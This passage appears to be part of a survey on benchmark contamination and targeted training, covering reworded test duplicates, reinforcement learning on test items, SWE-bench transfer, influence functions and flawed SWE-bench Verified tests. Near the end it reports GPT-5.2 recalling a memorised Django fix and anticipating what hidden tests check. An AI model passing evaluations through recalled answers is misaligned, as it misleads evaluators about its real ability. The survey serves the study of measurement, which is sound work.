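During this part of training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. The rise was gradual and did not look suspicious. Over the same period, the model also gained 18.3 points on the HumanEval programming tasks and 9.0 on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. Nobody trained the same model without the GPQA questions, so the 11-point rise does not measure the effect of contamination. Some of the rise presumably came from whatever improved the other science scores.

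The developers withdrew the GPQA results and removed the questions from the dataset. They now check each dataset's training portion against its original publication, which would have prevented the mistake. They also screen the final training data for word sequences shared with their tests. This screening would probably have missed many of the reworded questions, since such filters caught few semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

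The part of the plan that worked as intended raises a harder question. Training on reworded questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks breaks no usual rule, but it is training on the test task. If some of those benchmarks are also in the evaluation suite, Soofi S practised for them and some of its competitors may not have. We know this only because the consortium published its data. (GPQA itself no longer separates the strongest models. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) records a top score of 95.45% and says the company has stopped running the test on new releases.)

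### Training on half a benchmark

To find out how far the gains from duplicates reach, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. They tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark from a supposedly similar domain. The table shows accuracy for the main versions of the experiment.

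| Benchmark and training | Practised half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (murder mysteries), before training | – | 66.0% | TrueDetective: 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Reworded, with some clues changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| **ZebraLogic**, before training | – | 36.9% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Reworded | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
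| **MBPP**, before training | – | 46.4% | HumanEval: 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The clearest result is on MuSR, where accuracy rose by more than 20 points on mysteries the model had never practised. It rose just as much on the ones it had practised, so memory of particular mysteries can't explain the gain.

It also means that the duplicates' overlap with the test hardly mattered. For the unpractised half of the test, a reworded mystery from the other half is just another practice mystery. Newly invented mysteries of the same type might have helped as much, and no contamination check would flag them. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. In a shorter training run, solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised accuracy to about 82%, compared with about 86% for Claude's.

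The researchers also trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data that were most similar to MuSR but not duplicates of it. MuSR accuracy barely changed, and they conclude that similarity of topic is not enough. But even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and none contained a problem like those in MuSR. The comparison therefore shows only that loosely related text didn't help, which is less surprising than their conclusion.

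Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect, and training on the most heavily altered versions lowered accuracy to about 28%. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. On MBPP, training on exact copies mainly improved scores on the practised tasks, as memorisation would predict, while training on reworded copies improved scores on both halves. The 7-point gain on the unpractised half is weak evidence by itself, because its standard error is nearly 5 points if the two scores are treated as independent.

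### Did the gains stop at the edge of the benchmark?

The controls are too weak to show that these gains didn't carry over to related benchmarks, so we can't call the gains shallow. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. Its reasoning about mysteries could have improved noticeably without lifting its score far above chance. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with those.

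HumanEval is a much better control for MBPP. Both consist of short programming tasks, and Olmo 3's HumanEval score had plenty of room to rise or fall. It rose by almost 12 points after the model was trained on reworded MBPP tasks. This result, from the best of the three controls, suggests that gains can reach a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat scores on the other two controls are only weak evidence against transfer.

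They also tested duplicates at a rate meant to be realistic. Among the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates, which gives a rate of about 4 in 10,000 texts (0.001 × 0.40). They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples each, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 items after ten passes through the data.

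| Model | Without duplicates | With reworded duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

The two Qwen results are more convincing than the Olmo one. Halfway through training, the Olmo models scored about the same (56.5% with duplicates and 57.4% without), and part of the later gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse. All the p-values are below 0.05, but they account for variation between test items, not between training runs.

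This dose is probably not natural. The rate comes from MBPP, a set of beginners' programming exercises of a kind common online, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR. Applying the rate to 125 items at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training data, a large share for one kind of puzzle. The rate seems high even for MBPP. If it held for each of the 257 test tasks, about 10% of all training texts would duplicate one of them, unless many texts count for several tasks. The 10 to 11 points are better understood as the effect of modest practice on one task format than as an estimate of how much a typical benchmark score is inflated.

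### Reinforcement learning on the test itself

In the experiments above, the models imitated worked solutions. Developers also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much it helps a model trained in this way to practise on the test questions themselves instead of on separate training questions. They define the "Oracle Performance Gap" as

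gap = (test score after training on the test questions − test score after training on the training questions) / test score after training on the test questions.

A large gap means seeing the particular test questions gives a big advantage. The table shows test scores for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on 10% of the training questions | Trained on all training questions | Trained on the test questions | Gap |
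|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.5% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 40.8% | 44.7% | 42.6% | −5.1% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 75.6% | 0.7% |

Training on the test questions themselves gave almost no advantage over training on other questions of the same kind. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions unseen is no longer enough to measure generalisation. The same result can be described more favourably, as training that generalised almost perfectly to new questions of the same kind. Memorisation contributed almost nothing to the gains in this experiment, which makes sense because reinforcement learning gave the model no solutions to copy, only a signal about whether its own answers were right.

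The result can't show how much the model learned about mathematics or medicine. On HeadQA, a tenth of the training questions produced 20 of the 23 points gained. Those questions contain very little medical content, so the model was probably learning mostly how to answer questions of that kind. Giving the models the same fine-tuning removed differences between them in much the same way.

The paper contrasts these small gaps with much larger ones from imitation. On MATH, a model trained to imitate worked solutions scored 42.0% when the solutions were to the training questions and 64.2% when they were to the test questions. But the model scored 68.8% before this training, so this version of imitation made it worse even when it trained on the test. A better version might have produced a smaller gap.

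Averages can also hide a gap on hard problems. When the researchers trained a model only on the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems, it solved 64% of those same problems, compared with 52% to 57% for models trained on the easier levels. The difference could come from familiarity with the particular problems or from practice at that level of difficulty.

In another experiment, they trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems with very similar content and tested it on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. Accuracy rose by 17.5 points on the nearest set and by less than a point on the next. On the furthest set it fell by 2.5 points, which the paper takes as evidence that narrow training can do harm. But 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, so the drop could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the benefit shrinks quickly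 as the problems become less similar, although the sets are small for that conclusion too.

### From one coding task to another

Model developers often present a good score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs to fix, as evidence of general coding ability. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores are good evidence, using seven public models that other teams had trained for SWE-bench. They wrote three new kinds of task using Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the items in the standard version of SWE-bench. The model had to write a missing function, finish a half-written one, or repair a broken one from an error report. The fourth test was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

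The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was built from.

| Model | SWE-bench | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
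| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Targeted training raised SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 points but did not generally improve performance on the other tasks, even though three of those tasks used code from the project that dominates SWE-bench. Performance was worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench.

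That count alone is weak evidence of harm, since 28 coin tosses give 18 or more heads about 9% of the time. Each score also comes from a single attempt per task, so small changes mean little. The pattern across tasks is more interesting than the total, because six of the seven models improved slightly at writing functions, while six got worse at finishing them and six at repairing them.

Some of the losses may be due to the test conditions. The developers had trained these models to work as agents, but the new tasks gave them a single prompt and no tools. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM sometimes didn't follow the instructions at all. Agent training may have made the models worse at answering in one step without removing the knowledge the tasks require.

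Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models on each of the Django tasks separately, without agents. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, performance was worse in 13 of 18 comparisons. This is cleaner evidence, because the tasks came in similar formats from the same code. However, the training was deliberately simple, and the models are small and old by current standards. A leading developer that trains on hundreds of kinds of programming task at once may get much broader gains.

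### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

DeepSWE-Preview, the one model in the table that improved on most of the other tasks, was trained with reinforcement learning. A single case proves little, but other studies also find that reinforcement learning tends to preserve or extend abilities better than imitation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared the two methods on models trained only on mathematics. Outside mathematics, imitation produced uneven results and left some skills worse than before training. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its gains there were limited.

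*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports useful transfer from reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. This training raised accuracy on GSM8K's school problems from 83% to 88%, whereas imitation alone left it at 82%. The rise on MATH-500, from 13% to 65%, is harder to interpret because imitation alone reached 55%. The paper relies on GSM8K because the original model already gave its answers to those problems in the right format.

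Transfer also seems to be stronger in some directions than in others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains improved a small Qwen model's performance on mathematics, but its performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on those tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains in nine of twelve cases where a model was trained on one domain and tested on another. Training on mathematics improved performance in every other domain, while training on database queries slightly reduced performance on mathematics.

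These two studies disagree about whether training in other domains improves performance in mathematics, possibly because they started from models with different amounts of mathematics in pretraining. If a model's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, almost any training in careful reasoning may help it use that knowledge, which would look like transfer of a new skill.

Training may also transfer only part of a skill. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained models on artificial tasks and then tested them on mathematics. Training on a mixture of tasks helped them choose a good approach to harder problems, while a model trained on less varied tasks was better at carrying out long calculations. The paper concludes that strategy transfers but reliable execution still requires training in the domain itself. For the insurer, a model trained on mathematics might therefore plan a sensible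 analysis of a contract but misread some of its clauses.

The kind of feedback can matter as much as the subject. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved performance in mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training that only checked final answers improved performance on open-ended requests much less. Legal advice and most office work are closer to these open-ended requests.

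All this evidence comes from fairly small models, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how far reinforcement learning transfers as still actively debated. It seems reasonable to expect some transfer from targeted training, but not to assume that it reaches a given domain without testing it there.

### Comparing scores on many benchmarks

Few outsiders can retrain models, but anyone can collect published scores. If a developer has trained heavily for one benchmark, its model should score higher on that benchmark than its results on others would suggest. Testing this requires a way to compare scores across benchmarks of different difficulty.

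Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a simple statistical model to 1,324 scores, from 179 language models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the language model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a language model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%.

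For example, the fit gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65 and the older GPT-4o 1.77. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%, and GPT-4o should score σ(3 × −0.23), or 33%. If GPT-4o scored 60% instead, that would be much higher than expected from its other results, and training for that benchmark would be one explanation.

The real data contain some differences of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google more on tasks that combine text with images. Such a focus would be a training preference, but not necessarily gaming.

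They also looked for benchmark gaming in general. They counted a benchmark as targeted if at least one of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, which left 9 targeted benchmarks and 10 others. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on a common scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different choices of that benchmark.

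Capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the targeted benchmarks. The leading models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. The researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups to see whether chance could produce such a difference. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the test found no significant evidence of gaming.

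With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation from the average p-value suggests that the data would also be compatible with a difference of 0.3 units, more than half a year of progress. The division into groups is also crude. A developer can train for a benchmark without publishing its score, and general training on code should help with an "untargeted" test such as CadEval, where models write code for 3D designs. Both problems would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

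### Targeting that every developer shares

Even a much larger version of this test would miss targeting that all developers do equally. Suppose that training for a benchmark makes every model perform as if its capability were g units higher. The predicted score becomes

σ(α × (C + g − D)) = σ(α × (C − (D − g))).

The right-hand side is the score of an untrained model on a benchmark that is g units easier. Because a shared boost and an easier benchmark produce the same scores, the fit lowers the benchmark's difficulty and leaves every capability unchanged. On the invented benchmark, a shared boost of 0.5 would raise GPT-5 from 88% to 97% and GPT-4o from 33% to 69%, and the estimated difficulty would fall from 2 to 1.5.

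The shared benchmark doesn't solve this, because the difference between the two sets of capability estimates is zero whether or not that benchmark is targeted. If it is untargeted, both sets stay accurate and the targeted benchmarks look easier, and if it is targeted, both sets rise by the same amount.

The boost from targeted training is hard to detect even by comparing newer models with older ones that predate the benchmark and so can't have been trained for it. Newer models are usually also more capable, so a boost that only they receive looks much like a benchmark with a steeper slope. If the boost grows in proportion to capability, a steeper slope and a different difficulty reproduce it exactly.

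Castillo's regression on the pelican drawings had the same weakness, but it matters more here because the leading developers have probably all targeted code. They all sell coding assistants and publish results on many of the same tests. Comparing their scores can show that one developer focused on code more than the others, but not how much they all gained from focusing on it.

Detecting a boost shared by all models requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' own scores. For instance, an evaluator could find two sets of tasks that skilled people complete equally often in the same time, one from a heavily targeted domain and one from a domain that no developer targeted. If every model did far better on the first set, shared targeting would be a plausible explanation. Another is that some tasks that people find equally hard may differ in difficulty for language models,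 regardless of what the models were trained on.

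## Can the training data or the network's workings settle the question?

Besides using scores, researchers with enough access can trace an answer to the training documents that made it more likely, or examine the computation inside the network that produced it.

### Tracing an answer to documents

The ideal way to measure a document's effect on an answer is to retrain the model without it, as in counterfactual memorisation. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It gives the approximate change in the probability of an answer if a document had counted for slightly more or less in training. For a document d and an answer a,

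influence of d on a ≈ g(a) · H⁻¹ · g(d).

Here g(d) lists, for each parameter, how strongly a small change in that parameter affects the model's loss (its prediction error) on the document, and g(a) does the same for the answer. If the two lists match well, learning the document also makes the answer more likely. H, the curvature, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Dividing by H gives more weight to parameters that the rest of the data hardly constrain.

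Suppose an invented model has two parameters, g(d) is (2, 1), g(a) is (1, 3) and the curvatures are 4 and 1. The influence is (2 × 1)/4 + (1 × 3)/1 = 3.5, and most of it comes from the second parameter. For a model with billions of parameters, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it, for example by treating the layers as independent.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for the result of two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line between two points, or the solution to a linear equation. The researchers then ranked 5 million pretraining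 documents by their influence on each answer.

The 500 most influential documents included one containing the answer for 55% of factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger, but for only 7.4% and 0% of reasoning questions. For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show a method instead. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, but there was usually no such overlap between factual questions. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying general procedures rather than retrieving answers.

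The missing answers are weaker evidence for this than the shared methods are. When the researchers searched part of the 5 million documents, they found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The models could have relied on those documents but apparently didn't. For the slope and equation questions, however, the search found answers to only three steps, so the top 500 may lack answers because the 5 million documents contain few of them.

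Ruis and colleagues also consider whether the models do retrieve their reasoning, but from documents so rare that the sample missed them. They think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and that seems right. It would be harder to rule out for a difficult benchmark problem that appears on only a few websites.

The study left out fine-tuning, where much targeted training happens. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to that stage and found that mathematics and code examples each influenced reasoning in the other domain. Difficult examples from both domains had the most influence on mathematical reasoning, while easy coding tasks had the most influence on reasoning about code.

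### Checking influence by retraining

Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents. They couldn't feasibly do the same with pretraining data, but two recent studies have done so with much smaller models.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained models with about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 points of English grammar. For instance, a model should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". For each point, they set aside the sentences that illustrate it directly. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained.

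Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency were removed. The extra drop occurred for all 15 points of grammar in all five models. Removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models generalised from related sentences and that influence functions can find those sentences. However, the largest drops were generally on grammar that the models had not learned well.

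Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) obtained less encouraging results in *Under the Influence*, especially for facts. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular construction or fact. For test items that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the sentences responsible. Across four grammatical constructions, between 30% and 86% of the best method's top ten sentences were correct. For facts, at most 35% were. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on the construction where the best method scored 30%.

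For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these rankings were probably errors, since the method favoured very short fragments. But a model may also learn a fact partly from sentences that don't state it. When the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned a less common name alone, accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered well fell only from 20.5% to about 17%. *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly found that removing documents relevant to a fact makes a model less likely to learn it but doesn't always prevent the model from learning it.

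These results make Ruis and colleagues' factual percentages hard to interpret, because a document that states the answer may not be the one the model learned it from. Their finding about reasoning is less affected, because it is based on many documents that share a method, and Dai and colleagues confirmed by retraining that a model can depend on that kind of indirect evidence.

Influence functions require a model's weights and its training data, so few people can use them on a leading model. Even for the developer, ranking all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) looks for memorisation in individual steps of a model's reasoning. It names only OLMo and Pythia as examples of models with fully searchable pretraining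 data, and says Pythia is too weak for many of the tasks. Among the tasks it could test, it found that memorisation increased with complexity and with unusual inputs, and often led to mistakes. The search for reworded test items in Olmo 3's data also depended on that data being fully searchable.

### Inspecting two networks that write database queries

Examining the network requires its weights but not its training data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a position paper from March 2026, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr argue that evaluators should check both whether a model's answers are right and how it reaches them. They call this mechanism-aware evaluation.

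To demonstrate it, they trained two copies of a 33-million-parameter network to turn English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the correct query was "SELECT website FROM backup", because the database had a table called "backup" with a column called "website". One copy's training examples all included the database's schema, a description of its tables and columns. The other copy was trained without schemas, so it had to learn which names usually go with which English words.

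| | Trained without the schema | Trained with the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Correct table and column names | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| Entirely correct queries | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| Prompt pairs passing inspection | 59% | 76% |

The first two rows show results on unseen examples, with each copy tested the way it was trained. The copy without the schema got almost 94% of the names right for databases it couldn't see, presumably because the same pairs of words, such as "url" and "website", recurred in the test. It would be of little use to a company whose column had an unusual name.

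For the inspection, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed by one word in the schema. A pair passed if it met three conditions:

1. Changing the word changed the network's preference between two possible answers by at least a set amount.
2. Copying the network's internal activity at that word from the original run into the altered run, at a single layer, restored at least 90% of the original preference.
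3. The layer that worked most often across all the pairs also worked for this one.

The copy trained with the schema reacted more strongly to the changed word and passed more often. Most of its passes depended on the first three layers, which Habibi and colleagues interpret as a reusable mechanism for checking the schema.

The inspection separated the two copies less well than this suggests. A network that never saw a schema in training should not have a mechanism for using one, yet it passed 59% of the time. The second condition may be too easy to meet. The two prompts differ by only one word, so restoring the network's early representation of that word restores almost everything that differed between the runs.

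The paper says that surface measures dramatically understate the difference between the copies, because the inspection found a 17-point gap in passes while the gap in correct names was only about 5 points. But the gap in entirely correct queries was 22 points, larger than the one the inspection found. Giving both copies databases with unusual column names would probably have shown the difference more clearly, without any need to inspect either network.

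Habibi and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined correct method and acknowledge that the pass thresholds need a more principled basis. Scaling the proposal to large models is also a problem, because their test queries all followed one simple pattern, while a large model may have several ways to solve the same problem and use different ones for different wordings.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

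If a model stores memorised text separately from its general skills, researchers could remove that text and see which abilities remain. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using loss curvature, as influence functions do.

Small changes to the weights that store a memorised passage greatly increase the model's error on that passage but have little effect on other text. Curvature measures how sharply the error rises when the weights change. If one component of the weights has a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and zero for the rest, its average curvature is only 0.1, far below that of a component with a curvature of 5 for every text. Merullo and colleagues therefore removed the components with the lowest average curvature from three of the model's 32 layers.

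The model originally recited 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and 3.4% afterwards. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
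| Answering questions about a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

One GSM8K problem shows what the model lost. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the removal, the model correctly worked out, in identical words, that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160. It then added 20, 80 and 160, and got the correct total of 260 before the removal but 220 after it.

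The model may have memorised its sums and reasoned its way through the rest, but there are other possible explanations. Merullo and colleagues say that the removed components might instead contain precise machinery for calculation that few texts require. Arithmetic may also be easier to damage, since one wrong digit ruins a sum, while a slightly less accurate model can often still choose the right option in a logic question. The removal also did some general damage, raising perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

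For this reason, the method can't correct a benchmark score for contamination. A model that had never seen GSM8K would probably also score lower on it after losing these weights, because it would be worse at arithmetic. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues work, calls the method "not yet mature". It leaves open how removing these weights would affect advanced mathematics in more capable models.

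Memories may also be harder to separate from skills than the recitation figures suggest. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) calculated curvature exactly in a small image classifier that had memorised 500 images of random noise. When they kept only the highest-curvature components of the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all of its accuracy on real photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, they could not separate memories from skills at all. In a version trained with some wrong labels, the separation was clearer when they calculated the curvature from correctly labelled images alone. Someone studying a commercial model would rarely know which of its training data to leave out of the calculation.

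Other removal experiments had mixed results on how cleanly memorised text can be removed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) almost eliminated recitation in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters by removing a tiny share of the parameters, with little effect on other text. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) greatly reduced recitation by removing redundant attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Performance held up on the benchmark used to choose the heads, which is a lenient test. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) had only partial success, particularly with ordinary text, and suggests that such memories may share mechanisms with general abilities.

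### Memories that depend on reasoning

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found direct evidence that generalisation and memorisation share mechanisms. They trained a small network on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had random wrong answers. For example, 3012 + 2473 might be given as 7143 instead of 5485. The network first learned to add, and for a while it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It memorised the wrong answers only later.

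Even then, the network still did the addition. Just before the last layer, the researchers could read the correct first digit from its internal activity for about half of the mislabelled sums, and the memorised wrong digit for only about 10%. The last layer then replaced the correct digit with the memorised one almost every time.

In a second task, the network answered questions such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. It must identify the mentor, Drew, to work out the answer, but not to recite a memorised wrong one. Yet when the researchers erased the information about the mentor from the network's activity, it also became much worse at recalling memorised wrong answers. Removing a skill can therefore damage a memory, just as removing memories damaged OLMo-2's arithmetic.

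Memorisation and generalisation also mix in a much larger model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Another uses something like a memorised addition table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model uses the same table in quite different contexts, so a remembered fact is part of a general procedure.

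It would be misleading to label such a success "memorised" or "generalised" on the basis of its mechanism, because the mechanism and the dependence on a test item are separate facts, and finding out one doesn't settle the other. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a model may remember that 9 × 2 is 18 and still work out for itself that it should multiply those numbers. Remembering the product doesn't by itself make the success a case of memorisation, because the model need not have seen Janet's problem. Conversely, a model could have learned a fully general method for such problems from that one example. Inspection would then find a real procedure, even though the success depended on seeing the test item.

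Neither the training data nor the network's workings directly reveal training preference. The documents on slopes that influenced Command R could have come from an ordinary web crawl or from a deliberate effort to add more mathematics and code, and the resulting procedure might look the same inside the network either way. Evaluators would need the developer's records of how it chose the data to tell which happened.

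## What did these methods reveal about coding benchmarks?

Contamination, targeted training and faulty tests have all affected SWE-bench, the best-known family of coding benchmarks. OpenAI released one version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. It then recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation later that year.

### How a bug report becomes a test item

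Each SWE-bench item starts with an issue, which is a public report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source project. The project has since accepted a programmer's fix, along with some tests. SWE-bench gives the model the text of the issue and the code as it was just before the fix, and asks it to solve the problem.

The model solves an item only if its code passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

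This is an efficient way to collect realistic problems, but the people who wrote the tests had one particular fix in mind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, rejected correct solutions. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

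### Tests that reject correct fixes

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on those 500 items rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 items, the tests required details of the original fix. One issue is a request for the code-checking tool pylint to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 items, the tests checked for things the issue didn't mention. For example, one fix to the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark item describes only one.

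The 59.4% applies only to the audited items, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 flawed items are 16.4% of the full benchmark's 500 items, and there may be more among the 362 that the audit left out. An audit of failures is also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those items even when their fixes are incomplete.

### Models that knew the fixes

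OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the text, fix and tests for each item. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to elicit the same information from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced a fix or specific problem text for some items.

The published examples vary in strength as evidence of memorisation. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini described the problem and wrote the exact corrected line, which stops usernames from ending in a line break. This is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the item or its fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the fix deleted those lines, so a model taking the test would see them anyway. GPT-5.2, given a hint about an issue, produced the two lines that the fix added. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, although the model put the lines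 too early in the function, where they would block some valid logins.

These examples show that contamination occurred but not how much, because OpenAI doesn't report how many items each model could reproduce. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is therefore plausible but unquantified. When BenchChecker excluded bugs from familiar projects, the best 2025 score fell by only about four points.

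### How a faulty test rewards memory

Faulty tests and contamination distort benchmark scores more together than separately. If the tests require something that the issue doesn't mention, a model that remembers the fix can pass, while a model that has never seen it will usually fail, however good its solution is.

One item asks for Django's web forms to be able to edit existing records without creating new ones. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the item's description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the item, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1, and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI gives this as an example of how the model solved 31 items that should have been almost impossible.

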